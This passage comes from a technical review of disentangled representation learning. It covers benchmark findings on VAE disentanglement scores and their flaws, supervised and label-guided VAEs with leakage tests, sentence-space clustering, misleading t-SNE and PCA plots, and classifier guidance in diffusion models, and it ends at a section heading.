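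No method was consistently better than the others. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores, and method and regularization strength together explained 59 per cent. The random seed accounted for the rest, and its effect was often large enough for a run with a poor setting to score higher than a run with a good one. These shares varied widely. For MIG, the method alone explained 10 per cent of the variance on a noisy version of dSprites and 72 per cent on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys.

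Users cannot easily recognize the lucky runs, because every score in the study needs either many labelled images or control over the process that generates them. Locatello and colleagues looked for substitutes that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term and the training objective, but found none that was consistently related to disentanglement. They also tried choosing settings on one data set and using them on another. When they kept the data set and the score and changed only the seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random one in 81.9 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.6 per cent with a new data set, and to 52.7 per cent with a new data set and a new score. Even with a good setting, a user would not know which of its 50 runs to keep. A paper that reports one well-disentangled model trained without labels shows that such models exist, but does not establish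 a method for obtaining them.

Models also ranked differently depending on the score. Locatello and colleagues picked out two models trained on Shapes3D that looked similarly disentangled when they varied one coordinate at a time and inspected the decoded images. One had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while the other had 0.33 and 0.94. The scores differ partly because MIG measures compactness and DCI disentanglement measures modularity, and partly because they estimate the relation between factors and coordinates in different ways. Replacing decision trees with mutual information could change the ranking of models even when the rest of the calculation stayed the same. Locatello and colleagues recommended the DCI calculation, ideally with both decision trees and mutual information.

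Finally, they tested the common argument that disentangled representations make later learning easier. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from the latent vectors, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled examples. If disentanglement reduces the amount of data needed, a classifier trained on 100 examples should come closer to the accuracy of one trained on 10,000 when the representation is more disentangled. This did not happen reliably. Higher MIG and DCI scores correlated with better data efficiency for decision trees on Shapes3D, and on some data sets higher disentanglement scores correlated with higher overall accuracy. The correlation with accuracy is hard to interpret because some scores may partly measure how much information the latent vector contains.

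The negative result is limited to tasks like predicting factors from a latent vector, which don't require the factors to occupy separate coordinates, as the linear classifier for the sum-and-difference code shows. Locatello and colleagues cite other experiments in which disentanglement did help, including one on visual puzzles that require reasoning about how factors change across a series of images. Few of the models in the study were well disentangled, and all learned from simple images whose factors varied independently.

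### Training on correlated factors

Träuble and colleagues removed the independence. They trained 4,260 models on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D in which two factors were correlated. The main unsupervised part used the same six methods and comprised 2,880 models. In one version of Shapes3D, for example, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. The probability of a pair of values c₁ and c₂ was proportional to

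exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α matches the ranges of the two factors and σ sets the strength of the correlation. The values of σ were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 of the range, plus an uncorrelated version for comparison. At σ = 0.2, two values half the range apart are about 4 per cent as likely as a matched pair. At σ = 0.7 they are about 77 per cent as likely.

The team measured mixing with a score for each pair of factors, which is higher when the two share latent coordinates. On Shapes3D, the average score for object size and viewing angle rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.13 at σ = 0.7, 0.26 at σ = 0.4 and 0.38 at σ = 0.2, while the typical score for other pairs stayed near 0.09. The effect was much weaker on dSprites and MPI3D, where the correlated pair scored 0.17 and 0.20 at σ = 0.2, against 0.13 and 0.16 for other pairs.

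The team then examined the model with the best DCI score among the 180 trained on the most strongly correlated version of Shapes3D. One of its coordinates changed size and viewing angle together, along the direction of the correlation. Another changed them in a perpendicular direction, over a smaller range. The theory of correlated factors predicts this kind of code. The model had separated the remaining factors well. Scores averaged over all factors did not reliably reveal that size and viewing angle were entangled, so someone who selected models by DCI could easily miss it.

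Träuble and colleagues removed much of the mixing with a small number of labels. They used labelled images to find the two mixed coordinates, fitted a linear regression from them to size and viewing angle, and replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. With 100 labels, the mixing score at σ = 0.2 fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it fell only to 0.15, still about twice the value for other pairs. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.10. This linear correction can fail for factors without a natural order, such as colour, or when factors are mixed across more than two coordinates. It also leaves the decoder unchanged, so a user who wants to edit images must convert the new coordinates back into the old ones. Training on pairs of images that differ in one factor worked better and often produced a perfect DCI score despite the correlation.

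Models with mixed coordinates could sometimes still handle new combinations of factors. Träuble and colleagues gave their best model images of large objects at small viewing angles, which had numerically zero probability in the training data, and it reconstructed them. In the plane of the two mixed coordinates, lines of constant size and lines of constant angle formed a slanted grid, and the unseen combinations fell where the grid would continue. Changing the other factors from these points also produced the expected images. The model had therefore learned a regular relation between the two factors and the latent space, even though the axes of that space did not align with those factors. The evidence is a set of images, mainly from one model that the team chose because it separated the other factors well, so it shows that entangled models can handle new combinations but not how often they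 do.

### Flaws in the scores

Researchers have known since the early benchmarks that some scores rate entangled models too highly. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* compared MIG with Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE score, which resembles the FactorVAE score but uses a linear classifier. One entangled model ranked above 75 per cent of the others by the β-VAE score but above only 26 per cent by MIG.

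MIG has a related fault, in that it can fall when a model comes closer to having one coordinate for each factor. Mahon and colleagues describe a model whose first coordinate predicts both colour and shape with 75 per cent accuracy, while the second is pure noise. MIG matches both factors to the first coordinate and gives a score of about 0.19. If the second coordinate then learns to predict shape with 70 per cent accuracy, the score falls to about 0.13, because the first coordinate is no longer the only one that predicts shape. Mahon and colleagues correct this by matching each factor to a different coordinate.

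Mahon and colleagues also point out that most scores examine coordinates one at a time and can miss information spread across several. In the code a, b, ab from the table, for example, neither b nor ab alone carries information about the smile, but their product is exactly a. They propose two tests to detect such cases. One measures how well a factor can be predicted from its matched coordinate alone, and the other measures how much accuracy a small neural network loses when that coordinate is removed.

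By these tests, standard models were far from disentangled. For β-TCVAE on Shapes3D, a network given all the coordinates predicted the factors with 99.9 per cent accuracy. A network given only the coordinate matched to a factor achieved 20.1 per cent, after a correction for guessing. Removing that coordinate from the full set lowered accuracy by only 8.1 percentage points, so almost everything about a factor could be decoded from the coordinates that were supposed to be unrelated to it.

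Mahon and colleagues also checked which scores predict a classifier's accuracy on unseen combinations of shape and size. Across their three data sets, the single-coordinate test correlated with that accuracy at 0.85, compared with 0.57 for MIG and 0.46 for DCI disentanglement. But accuracy was close to chance on much of dSprites and MPI3D, so the comparison is more informative on Shapes3D alone. There, the single-coordinate test had only a small advantage over MIG (0.85 compared with 0.80).

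Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested disentanglement metrics without training any model. They computed latent vectors directly from known factor values, so they knew how entangled each code was and could attribute any wrong score to the metric. For codes that mixed all the factors linearly, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many coordinates as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many. A researcher comparing a small latent space with a large one could therefore mistake a difference in size for a difference in disentanglement.

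Joshi and colleagues also examined the mean correlation coefficient, the type of score that supported the identifiable VAE in simulation. It pairs each factor with one coordinate and averages the correlations. It approaches 1 for an entangled code when the factors are strongly correlated. With half as many coordinates as samples, it can reach 0.83 for pure noise, since some coordinate will match each factor by chance. No score they tested was reliable in every setting. They recommend using many more samples than coordinates and always reporting the score of a random code for comparison.

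A model can also score well while failing to separate some factors. Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, adds a constraint that raises the entropy of each latent coordinate. The method scored 0.891 on the FactorVAE metric on dSprites, against 0.847 for the next best β-VAE variant. Shi also found that a single coordinate tended to encode discrete factors such as shape and scale together.

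### Scores that do not need known factors

Outside these benchmarks, the true factor values aren't available, but another model can supply labels. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) used a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, to evaluate methods on animated figures and on Shapes3D. The scores differed from those based on the true labels, but the ranking of methods was almost the same. These are simple synthetic images, so the result doesn't establish that the approach works for factors that are harder to name.

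Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, tried to avoid labels entirely. Their bfVAE combines several earlier methods. It minimizes the reconstruction error plus

β · |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C| + γ · KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ))

C, which rises from zero during training, is a target for the amount of information in the latent vector. Setting C and γ to zero gives β-VAE, and setting C to zero and β to one gives FactorVAE.

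To evaluate the result, Lang and colleagues move one latent coordinate through a range of values, decode each one, and record how much every output feature varies. An output feature is a pixel in an image or a column in a table. This produces a matrix A with a row for each coordinate and a column for each feature. They average the matrix over several training runs after matching up the coordinates, whose order changes from run to run. Their latent space separation index then measures how little the rows overlap:

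index = c₁ · c₂ · Σ |Aₖᵢ − Aⱼᵢ| / Σ (Aₖᵢ + Aⱼᵢ)

Both sums run over all pairs of coordinates k and j and all features i. The factor c₁ lowers the index when the strongest associations cover only some of the features, and c₂ lowers it when one or two coordinates do most of the work. (A second version of the matrix comes from a regression of the coordinates on the input features.)

Suppose the smile changes only the mouth region of a face and the glasses change only the eye region. In the ideal code, the rows of A do not overlap and the index is 1. In the sum-and-difference code, each coordinate changes both regions equally, so the rows are identical and the index is 0. Unlike MIG or DCI, the index involves the decoder, which makes it more relevant to localised control.

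Lang and colleagues could check the index against known factors only on two simulated tables, with 15 and 100 columns. They report that it rises and falls with two scores that use the true factors, but only the larger table broadly supports this, with β-VAE last by every measure. On the smaller table, DIP-VAE-I ranks third of six by the index but last by the older β-VAE score, while β-VAE ranks last by the index and third by the FactorVAE score. The index also depends on how the matrix is estimated. For bfVAE on a table of football statistics, it was 0.132 from decoded outputs and 0.455 from the regression. On images, bfVAE scored higher than the five other methods, but its values were low, at 0.116 for photographs of faces and 0.184 for handwritten digits.

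A disentangled model can have a low index. The colour and size of an object affect many of the same pixels, so a model with one coordinate for each would have overlapping rows. A model can also have a high index when its coordinates don't match the factors. In the example from the discussion of Allen's theorem, one lamp lights half of a wall and another lights all of it. If one unit of either lamp raises the brightness by one unit wherever it shines, a code with one coordinate per lamp has an index of about 0.27. A code that stores the brightness of each half has an index of 1, although neither coordinate corresponds to a lamp.

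Lang and colleagues call their index a non-causal proxy. It can show that the coordinates of a trained model affect different parts of the output. This is useful for a table whose columns are meaningful quantities, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. In an image, the parts are pixels, and someone still has to establish whether a group of pixels that change together corresponds to a feature such as a smile.

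## Training with labels in variational autoencoders

The benchmark models learned from images alone, and researchers checked afterwards which coordinate, if any, varied with a given factor. With labels, a designer can choose which coordinates should represent a factor before training. In a variational autoencoder, the designer can set a latent variable to the label's value, train a classifier on part of the latent vector, or give each label its own block of coordinates and classifier.

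### Fixing a latent variable to the label

Kingma and colleagues introduced the semi-supervised variational autoencoder in 2014, mainly to classify images when few of them had labels. Its latent vector has two parts, a variable y for the label and a continuous vector z for everything else, and the decoder rebuilds the image from both. Training sets y to the image's label if it has one; otherwise, a classifier q(y|x) inside the encoder gives a probability for each possible value of y.

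For a labelled image, training maximises a lower bound on log p(x, y):

L(x, y) = E_q(z|x,y)[log p(x|y, z)] + log p(y) − KL(q(z|x, y) ‖ p(z))

For an unlabelled image, it averages this bound over the classifier's guesses and adds their entropy H:

U(x) = Σ_y q(y|x) · L(x, y) + H(q(y|x))

The classifier appears only in U, so it would learn nothing from the labelled images. Implementations therefore add α · log q(y|x) for those images, where the weight α must be tuned.

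To remove a person's glasses, a user encodes the photograph, changes the label y from 1 to 0 and decodes. *Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs* (Joy, Schmon et al., 2020) explains why this often works badly. A label contains much less information than the part of the image it describes. "Smiling" does not specify how wide the smile is or whether the teeth show, so the latent vector z has to store these details. But the details also indicate that the person is smiling, so switching y to "not smiling" gives the decoder conflicting inputs. The decoder may even learn to ignore y and use only z. Because y is binary, a user also cannot use it to make a smile slightly wider.

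### A classifier on part of the latent vector

Another option is to keep all the latent variables continuous. The designer reserves one part of the vector, z_c, for the labelled features and trains a classifier to predict the labels from it. For a labelled image, the objective is:

E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + α · E_q(z|x)[log q(y|z_c)]

For an unlabelled image, the last term drops out. The classifier and the autoencoder train together, so the encoder learns to put information about the labels into z_c.

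The classifier term is high whenever the labels can be decoded from z_c, however z_c arranges them. The sum-and-difference code for smiles and glasses would satisfy it fully. The rest of the latent vector could also encode the smile. The KL term discourages this duplication, because it penalizes the information in each coordinate separately, but it doesn't rule it out.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex*, training a variational autoencoder on recordings from neurons in the visual cortex of two macaques. They trained only some groups of latent coordinates to predict the category and rotation of the object the animal was viewing. They then shifted one group at a time and used a diffusion model to generate images that matched the shifted vector. Shifting different groups changed the object's pose, its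 category, or details within a category. These results are more informative than the classifier's accuracy alone.

### One block for each label

Joy and colleagues divide z_c further. In their characteristic capturing VAE (CCVAE), each label has its own block of coordinates, and its classifier receives only that block:

log q(y|z_c) = Σᵢ log q(yᵢ|z_cⁱ)

The sum-and-difference code now fails, because a classifier that receives only a + b cannot reliably recognise a smile.

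Each block also has its own prior, p(z_cⁱ|yᵢ), a Gaussian whose mean and spread depend on the label. The smile block has one distribution for smiling faces and another for all other faces. To add a smile, a user draws a new value for this block from the distribution for smiling faces and leaves the other blocks unchanged, and repeated draws give different smiles.

The objective for a labelled image is:

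E_q(z|x)[w · log(p(x|z) · p(z|y) / (q(y|z_c) · q(z|x)))] + log q(y|x) + log p(y)

with w = q(y|z_c)/q(y|x). The weight w averages 1 over draws of z and is larger for draws from which the classifiers predict the correct labels. The term log q(y|x), which trains the classifiers, follows from the derivation, so there is no α to tune.

Joy and colleagues tested the model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using 18 labels with one coordinate each and 27 unlabelled coordinates. They also used chest X-rays labelled for five conditions. To test the effect of changing one label's coordinate, they resampled it several times and mapped the pixels that varied. For "necktie" these were mostly around the neck, and for "smiling" they included the jaw line as well as the mouth. Changing the necktie coordinate also affected whether the person wore a shirt or had a bare neck. The label does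 not require the model to separate a necktie from the clothes usually worn with it.

They also tested whether label information had leaked into the unlabelled coordinates. They combined the labelled blocks of one photograph with the unlabelled coordinates of another, decoded the result, and ran a separately trained classifier on it. Ideally, the classifier would assign the labels the same log probabilities as for the first photograph. With labels for every training image, the average difference was 0.76 for the CCVAE, or roughly a factor of two in probability, and 1.14 for the semi-supervised VAE. With labels for only 0.4 per cent of the images, the differences were 1.18 and 2.12. Some of the difference may come from blurry decoding, since the test compares a decoded image with a real photograph.

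Generating new faces from labels alone was much harder. When all the training images were labelled, the classifier's predictions for the generated faces matched the requested labels 59.6 per cent of the time for the CCVAE and 61.1 per cent for the semi-supervised VAE. Two other models scored 50.1 per cent, which Joy and colleagues describe as random guessing. Yet the CCVAE predicted the labels of real faces with 90.0 per cent accuracy. The features could therefore be decoded from the blocks, but choosing the blocks' values gave only weak control over a newly generated face. On handwritten digits, where the only label was the digit itself, the corresponding generation accuracy was 97.3 per cent, so the weak control is not inherent in the method.

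### Leakage into other blocks

Many models split the latent vector into a class code and a style code, and the style code is supposed to contain no information about the class. Designers often push the style code's overall distribution towards a standard Gaussian and treat a close match as evidence that the class information is gone. Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026), in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, prove that in the worst case a match provides no such evidence. Suppose a style coordinate is positive for every smiling face and negative for every other face. If the two kinds of face are equally common, the coordinate's overall distribution can still be exactly Gaussian, even though its sign always shows whether the face is smiling.

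This matters when a user generates new images. To produce a 7, for example, the user draws a class code z_c from the prior for sevens and a style code z_s from the standard Gaussian. During training, however, the decoder received only pairs of codes from the same image. Bach and colleagues show that the mismatch between the two kinds of pairs is the sum of four non-negative terms:

KL(q(z_s) ‖ p(z_s)) + I(z_s; y) + E_y[KL(q(z_c|y) ‖ p(z_c|y))] + I(z_c; z_s | y)

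The usual check covers only KL(q(z_s) ‖ p(z_s)). The leakage is I(z_s; y), the information the style code carries about the class. The other terms measure how far the class code is from its prior and how strongly the two codes depend on each other within a class.

Bach and colleagues mainly tested a label-guided Wasserstein autoencoder, a relative of the variational autoencoder that matches the overall distribution of latent vectors to the prior. On handwritten digits, its class code grouped the images with 99.15 per cent accuracy, and the style code was close to Gaussian overall. A linear probe nevertheless recovered the digit from the style code with 100.0 per cent accuracy, where chance is 10 per cent. Only 16 per cent of generated images showed the requested digit. When style codes were exchanged between images, the digit followed the style code in 96.5 per cent of cases, so the decoder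 was using the digit information that had leaked into the style code.

Matching the style code to a Gaussian within each class lowered the probe's accuracy to 42.6 per cent and raised generation accuracy to 66 per cent. Another remedy left the trained model unchanged and drew style codes from a distribution fitted to the requested class. This raised generation accuracy to 97 per cent on digits, but to only 41 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of objects. The second remedy does not remove the leakage, so a model that generates the right digit 97 per cent of the time may still have a style code that contains a lot of class information.

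*Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2025) presents Aux-VAE, which penalises leakage during training. The model gives each labelled coordinate a narrow Gaussian prior centred on the known value of its factor. It also penalises correlations between powers of the known factors and powers of the remaining coordinates. This penalty can miss information spread over several coordinates, as in the code a, b, ab, where the smile can be recovered from b and ab together but not from either alone.

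A leakage test can fail in the same way if its probe is too simple. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) used LEACE to remove linearly decodable information about an attribute from four encoders' representations of CelebA faces. A linear probe then scored at chance on the data used for the erasure, as LEACE guarantees. On held-out faces, a linear probe scored slightly above chance, and a small neural network still recovered the attribute. In tests that took a second attribute into account, the network scored between 0.86 and 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A convincing leakage test therefore needs held-out data and a nonlinear probe.

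### When attributes are correlated

Labeling every factor of every image does not guarantee that a model will represent the factors separately. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with two factors, s₁ and s₂, with a correlation of 0.8. The model receives a noisy measurement of each, x₁ and x₂, and must compute one latent coordinate to predict s₁ and another to predict s₂. The paper's results are consistent with factors of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.1.

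Ordinary supervised training predicts s₁ as 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂. The second measurement helps because s₂ usually resembles s₁ and the noise in x₂ is independent of the noise in x₁. This is the best linear prediction as long as the correlation between s₁ and s₂ holds. On new data without that correlation, the x₂ term only adds error. The labels determine what each coordinate is trained to predict, but they don't restrict which measurements it depends on.

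| Training objective | Prediction of s₁ | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Labels, zero mutual information | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Labels, zero conditional mutual information | x₁ only | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Penalising the mutual information I(z₁; z₂) between the latent coordinates, a common remedy, makes the result worse. If z₁ determined s₁ and z₂ determined s₂, the coordinates would share at least as much information as the factors do, which is more than zero because the factors are correlated. Funke and colleagues prove that forcing the mutual information to zero must therefore remove information about at least one factor. In the example, the model subtracts 0.46x₂ from its prediction of s₁ to cancel the correlation, and loses accuracy even on data like its training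 set.

Funke and colleagues instead require the coordinates to be independent once either factor is known:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0

Suppose z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂. Among examples with the same s₁, z₁ varies only because of its own measurement noise, which is unrelated to z₂. The condition therefore holds, even though the two coordinates correlate at 0.73 over the whole data set. When the model is trained with labels only, z₁ also contains some of x₂, so the coordinates still vary together when s₁ is fixed. The conditional penalty removes this extra dependence and keeps the dependence that comes from the factors. It lowers explained variance by one percentage point on the correlated data.

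No formula gives the conditional mutual information for images, so Funke and colleagues train a second network, as in FactorVAE, to distinguish real latent vectors from shuffled ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. To penalise ordinary mutual information, they shuffle the blocks across the whole batch. For the conditional version, they shuffle the other attributes' blocks only among images that share one value of an attribute, such as smiling faces. The conditional method needs discrete attributes, and it takes more computation as the number of attributes and values grows.

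The CelebA training sets were constructed so that most men were smiling and most women were not. The model trained only with labels failed to recognise non-smiling men in 49 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for the model with the conditional penalty. In a related experiment with partly covered digits, labels alone were enough when little of the image was covered, but models are more likely to rely on correlations when the direct evidence is poor.

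These experiments measure how reliably a feature can be predicted, not whether a user can edit it. Funke and colleagues avoided variational autoencoders because the standard objective encourages all latent coordinates to be independent, which conflicts with the conditional requirement. *CAD-VAE* (2025) applies the idea to a variational autoencoder. It adds a separate code for the information that two correlated attributes share, and minimises conditional mutual information given that code. The Aux-VAE of Ganguli and colleagues, by contrast, penalises any correlation between a known factor and the coordinates reserved for other factors. If the factors are correlated, this penalty conflicts with the requirement that each coordinate follow its own factor.

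### Clustering sentences by role and content

Labels can also shape a latent space after the autoencoder is trained. Zhang (2026), in *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, does this for short explanatory sentences such as "animals require oxygen for survival". The method dates from *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) and uses older language models. Each label combines a semantic role with a word, so the example has labels for "animals" as agent, "require" as predicate and "oxygen" as object.

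An autoencoder with BERT as its encoder and GPT-2 as its decoder first learns to compress and rebuild sentences. Zhang then freezes it and trains an invertible neural network, T, on its sentence vectors. Each of T's ten blocks scales and shifts half of the vector by amounts computed from the other half, a step that is easy to undo. A user can therefore change a vector in T's output space, map it back through T and decode it into a sentence.

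The unsupervised version trains T to turn the sentence vectors into a standard Gaussian cloud. The cluster-supervised version gives each combination of role and word its own Gaussian, centred on a point μ. For a sentence vector e, it maximises the following quantity, up to constants:

log |det T′(e)| − ‖T(e) − μ‖² / (2(1 − σ²))

The squared distance pulls the sentence towards the centre of its cluster, while the determinant prevents the network from shrinking everything to a point. Zhang set σ² to 0.6, so each cluster has a target variance of 0.4.

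Zhang compared both versions with Optimus, a variational autoencoder that also combines BERT and GPT-2. Three types of classifier predicted which of four words filled a given role, such as "human", "animal", "plant" or "something" for agents. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

| Role | Classifier | Optimus | Unsupervised network | Cluster-supervised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Nearest neighbours | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.979 |
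| Agent | Naive Bayes | 0.934 | 0.958 | 0.978 |
| Agent | Support vector machine | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Predicate | Nearest neighbours | 0.911 | 0.869 | 0.922 |
| Predicate | Naive Bayes | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| Predicate | Support vector machine | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| Object | Nearest neighbours | 0.934 | 0.914 | 0.954 |
| Object | Naive Bayes | 0.904 | 0.922 | 0.957 |
| Object | Support vector machine | 0.951 | 0.953 | 0.959 |

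Cluster supervision gives the best score in every row, but with the support vector machine it improves on Optimus by at most one percentage point. The largest gains are for naive Bayes, which treats the coordinates as independent within each class, just as the training objective treats them as independent within each cluster.

These models also learned from extra sentences that Zhang generated from the latent space. Without this data, supervision made a larger difference in a test with three predicates. The support vector machine's accuracy rose from 0.876 with Optimus to 0.967 with the supervised network, but it was already 0.954 with the unsupervised network, so most of the improvement did not depend on the cluster labels.

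### What the clusters show

The training objective increases as sentences move closer to the centres of their clusters, so finding clusters after training shows that the optimisation worked. A sufficiently flexible network could also cluster its training sentences by arbitrary labels. Testing on held-out sentences would show whether the network had learned a rule that applies to new ones, but neither Zhang's chapter nor its appendix describes a held-out test set for these scores.

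Clusters are more informative when the model is trained without labels. *Self-supervised Latent Space Optimization with Nebula Variational Coding* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses no human labels, only a loss that pulls latent vectors towards a chosen number of movable centres. On handwritten digits, the model formed ten clusters, one for each digit. The clustering itself is due to the loss, but its match with the digits is a finding about the data and the model.

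Zhang's network is invertible, so it can only rearrange the information about a sentence, not add to it. The rearrangement makes the information easier for simple classifiers to extract.

The rearrangement produces separation without disentanglement, because the distance to the centre depends on the whole vector and no coordinates belong to the predicate alone. The vector for a sentence with the predicate "require" also contains all the information about the sentence's agent and object. A leakage test would require dividing the vector into blocks first, which this method does not do.

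Stronger evidence comes from the decoder. Zhang mapped 100 vectors from each cluster back to the autoencoder and checked whether the decoded sentences had the right word in the right role. The share that did ranged from 80 to 100 per cent. But better classification scores did not reliably come with better decoding. In 15 comparisons with the unsupervised network, cluster supervision raised the share four times and lowered it eight times, though most of these differences are small enough to be noise.

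Zhang's main evidence for localised control comes from interpolation. Zhang decoded points along the straight line between the latent vectors of two sentences that shared a word. On the path from "humans require freshwater for survival" to "animals require food to survive", the cluster-supervised network kept the predicate "require" in all ten generated sentences, while Optimus kept it in five and also generated sentences such as "humans eat plants for food".

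Part of this advantage comes from the autoencoder. In another example in the appendix, with the same two end sentences, the plain autoencoder kept "require" in seven of ten sentences and the unsupervised network kept it in eight. Zhang reports that the cluster-supervised network preserved shared words best over 200 pairs of sentences, especially predicates.

Zhang also measured smoothness by dividing the semantic distance between the end sentences by the total distance along the path. A perfectly direct path would score 1. The average was 0.282 for the cluster-supervised network, 0.259 for the plain autoencoder, 0.251 for the unsupervised network and 0.220 for Optimus.

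Both end sentences lie in the "require" cluster, so a straight line between them is likely to stay inside it. The result shows that the decoder usually produces "require" throughout that region, which a classifier score could not establish. But this tests whether the verb is preserved while the agent and object change, whereas localised control requires changing one feature and preserving the rest. A direct test would move "animals require food" from the "require" cluster to the "eat" cluster and check that the decoded sentence still contained "animals" and "food".

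### What two-dimensional plots can invent or hide

Zhang illustrates the clusters with two kinds of plot. One uses t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a page so that neighbours in the latent space remain neighbours. For each pair of points, t-SNE computes an affinity from their distance d:

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)²/2σᵢ²)

It then looks for a two-dimensional arrangement with similar affinities. Earlier theory guarantees that sufficiently well-separated, round clusters in the data will appear as clusters in the plot. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that clusters in the plot do not guarantee such clusters in the data.

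Adding the same constant to every squared distance shrinks the numerator and denominator of the t-SNE affinity by the same factor, so the affinity does not change. Suppose points in the same cluster are at distance 1 and points in different clusters are at distance 3. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters and has a maximum of 1, is then 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the two distances to 31.64 and 31.76 and lowers the silhouette score to 0.004. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot. The width of the gap between two clusters in the plot is therefore no evidence of how far apart they are.

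Small changes in the data can also greatly change a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at equal distances from one another and obtained very different plots by changing the squared distances by about 1 per cent. They also took high-dimensional data with two real clusters and found that adding a single point at the centre made the clusters disappear from the plot. t-SNE often places distant outliers inside a cluster, and it cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others.

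A t-SNE plot coloured by labels that t-SNE did not use can still show that points with the same label tend to be neighbours, as when each island has one colour. Nearest-neighbour accuracy measures this more directly. For agents, Zhang describes a clear boundary between clusters and more concentrated points after supervision, but nearest-neighbour accuracy rose only from 0.972 for Optimus to 0.979.

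Principal component analysis (PCA), which Zhang also uses, projects the latent vectors onto the two directions in which they vary most. If a straight line separates two groups of points in a PCA plot, a flat boundary also separates them in the full space, which t-SNE doesn't guarantee. But groups that are separable in the full space can overlap in a PCA plot. Suppose two latent coordinates encode pose and lighting, each with a variance of 9, and a third is close to 1 for smiling faces and −1 for all others. The plot will show pose and lighting, with smiling and unsmiling faces mixed together, even though a threshold on the third coordinate separates them perfectly.

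## Classifier guidance and learned codes in diffusion models

Classifier guidance lets a user apply labels while a diffusion model generates an image, without changing the trained network. The autoencoders above instead use labels during training to shape their latent space. In classifier guidance, a separate classifier estimates the probability of the requested label given the current noisy image, and the sampler moves the image in the direction that raises this probability.

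### From Bayes' rule to a guided sampler

To generate images with label y, the sampler needs the score of noisy images that have that label. Bayes' rule gives

log p(xₜ|y) = log p(xₜ) + log p(y|xₜ) − log p(y)

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so it vanishes when we take the gradient:

∇ log p(xₜ|y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y|xₜ)

The first term on the right is the score that the diffusion model has already learned. The second is the gradient of the classifier's log probability with respect to the pixels. The classifier has to work at every step of sampling, so designers train it on noisy images.

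Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, multiplied the classifier's gradient by a guidance scale s. In terms of predicted noise, the rule is:

ε̂ = ε(xₜ) − s · √(1 − αₜ) · ∇ log p(y|xₜ)

Multiplying the gradient of log p(y|xₜ) by s is equivalent to raising p(y|xₜ) to the power s, so at each noise level the guided score is that of a distribution proportional to p(xₜ) · p(y|xₜ)^s. A scale of 0 ignores the label, a scale of 1 gives p(xₜ|y) by Bayes' rule, and larger scales favour images to which the classifier assigns the label y with the highest probability.

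Suppose the data are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the likelihood of the label is proportional to exp(−(x − 2)²/2), so the label is most probable at x = 2. Raising the likelihood to the power s and multiplying by the density of the data gives

exp(−x²/2 − s(x − 2)²/2)

up to a constant. This is a Gaussian with mean 2s/(1 + s) and variance 1/(1 + s). For s = 1 the mean is 1 and the variance 0.5, and for s = 4 they are 1.6 and 0.2. A larger scale moves the samples towards the label's peak and makes them more alike.

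### Why the sampler misses this target

The Gaussian just derived describes clean data, but the sampler works with noisy data. It multiplies the noisy density by a power of the noisy likelihood, which is not the same as applying the power first and then adding noise. For s = 4 and αₜ = 0.5, adding noise to the target gives a Gaussian with mean 1.13 and variance 0.60, while the guided score is that of a Gaussian with mean 1.62 and variance 0.43.

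Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, derived the exact output variance of the random and deterministic samplers for a Gaussian case that differs from this one only in scale and in the centre of the label. Solving the same equations for the means as well gives these results, assuming perfect scores and very small steps:

| | Mean, s = 1 | Variance, s = 1 | Mean, s = 4 | Variance, s = 4 |
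|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Random sampler | 1 | 0.5 | 1.88 | 0.14 |
| Deterministic sampler | 1 | 0.5 | 2.22 | 0.06 |

At scale 1 all three agree. At scale 4 the deterministic sampler overshoots even the point where the label is most probable, and its outputs vary much less than they should. Similar problems occur in images, where scales above 1 often reduce diversity and oversaturate colours, according to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026).

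### The original experiments

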